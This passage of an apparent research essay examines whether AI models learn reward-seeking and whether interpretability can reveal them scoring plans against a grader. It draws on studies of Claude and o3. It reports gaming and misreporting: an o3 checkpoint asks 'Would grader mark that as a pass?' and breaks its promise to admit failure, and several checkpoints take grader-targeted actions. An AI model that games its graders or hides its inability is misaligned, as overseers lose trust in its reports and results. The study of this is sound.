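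In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. On logarithmic scales, the boundary where it begins to dominate is close to a straight line, so each time the prior probability is divided by ten, the variety needed is multiplied by a roughly constant amount.

The same reasoning applies to any strategy that works widely, including doing what users want. Varied training favors reward-seeking over narrow tricks, but it favors reward-seeking over helpfulness only if graders sometimes reward what users don't want. The o3 results fit the prediction loosely, since the gap grew during training, but the researchers did not compare more and less varied training. OpenAI has separately reported that models reasoned more about such "meta" aspects of their situation as o3's training went on.

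### Candidates and scores inside a network

Foster thought the deeper problem was understanding the internal reasons for a model's decisions. If people could see why an agent expected a plan to get a high rating, they could tell whether it had found a way to fool the grader, even if they couldn't judge the plan themselves. Shah agreed that this would count as evaluating the plan accurately. Researchers can already partly do this by finding and changing internal activity that corresponds to a candidate or a goal.

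Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended with "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, it already had internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit", and the finished line ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending with "habit". When they added activity for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending with "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

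The model had thus represented possible endings in advance, and these influenced the words leading up to them. It's less clear that the model scored them. "Rabbit" and "habit" may have been active because training had made rhyming words likely at that point, with no separate comparison. If a later step had checked the candidates for rhyme, we might expect it to have rejected "green", although the intervention may have been strong enough to override the check. The researchers say their methods give a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they could easily have missed a scoring step.

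An older study, published in 2023 by Turner and others, examined a small network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese's location, and could partly redirect the mouse by changing them. The network also tended to head for the top right, so its choices depended on more than one goal. This fits shard theory's picture of several influences active in different contexts, but the study located a representation of a goal, not a score for each route.

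*Hippocampal representations of alternative possibilities are flexibly generated to meet cognitive demands* (2026) reports similar evidence from brain recordings of rats searching for rewards whose probabilities kept changing. The rats' brains represented alternative paths in proportion to the paths' current relative value, and these representations predicted the rats' next decisions. More distant options appeared mostly while the rats were updating their estimates of value. Value clearly affected which options the brain represented, and this effect kept up with recent changes, unlike the old liking for steak. But a stronger representation could either cause the choice or result from an evaluation somewhere else.

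Some researchers have looked for representations of the grader inside current language models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to cheat in, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward.

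That intervention comes close to meeting Foster's criterion, since it changed the model's representation of the grader and the model's actions changed too. It would be more convincing with a control that disturbed an unrelated representation equally, because a general disturbance can also lower a model's reward. It also doesn't show whether the model used its representation of the grader to generate actions or to choose between them.

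Scoring is clearest in models' written reasoning. In one transcript, a late o3 checkpoint considered admitting that it couldn't finish a task honestly. It wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?", predicted that the tests would fail, and decided to break its promise. The transcript contains a candidate, a predicted grade and a rejection, much like evaluation-child. The researchers chose it because it was so explicit. In their tests targeting reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so written reasoning can't account for all of the behavior.
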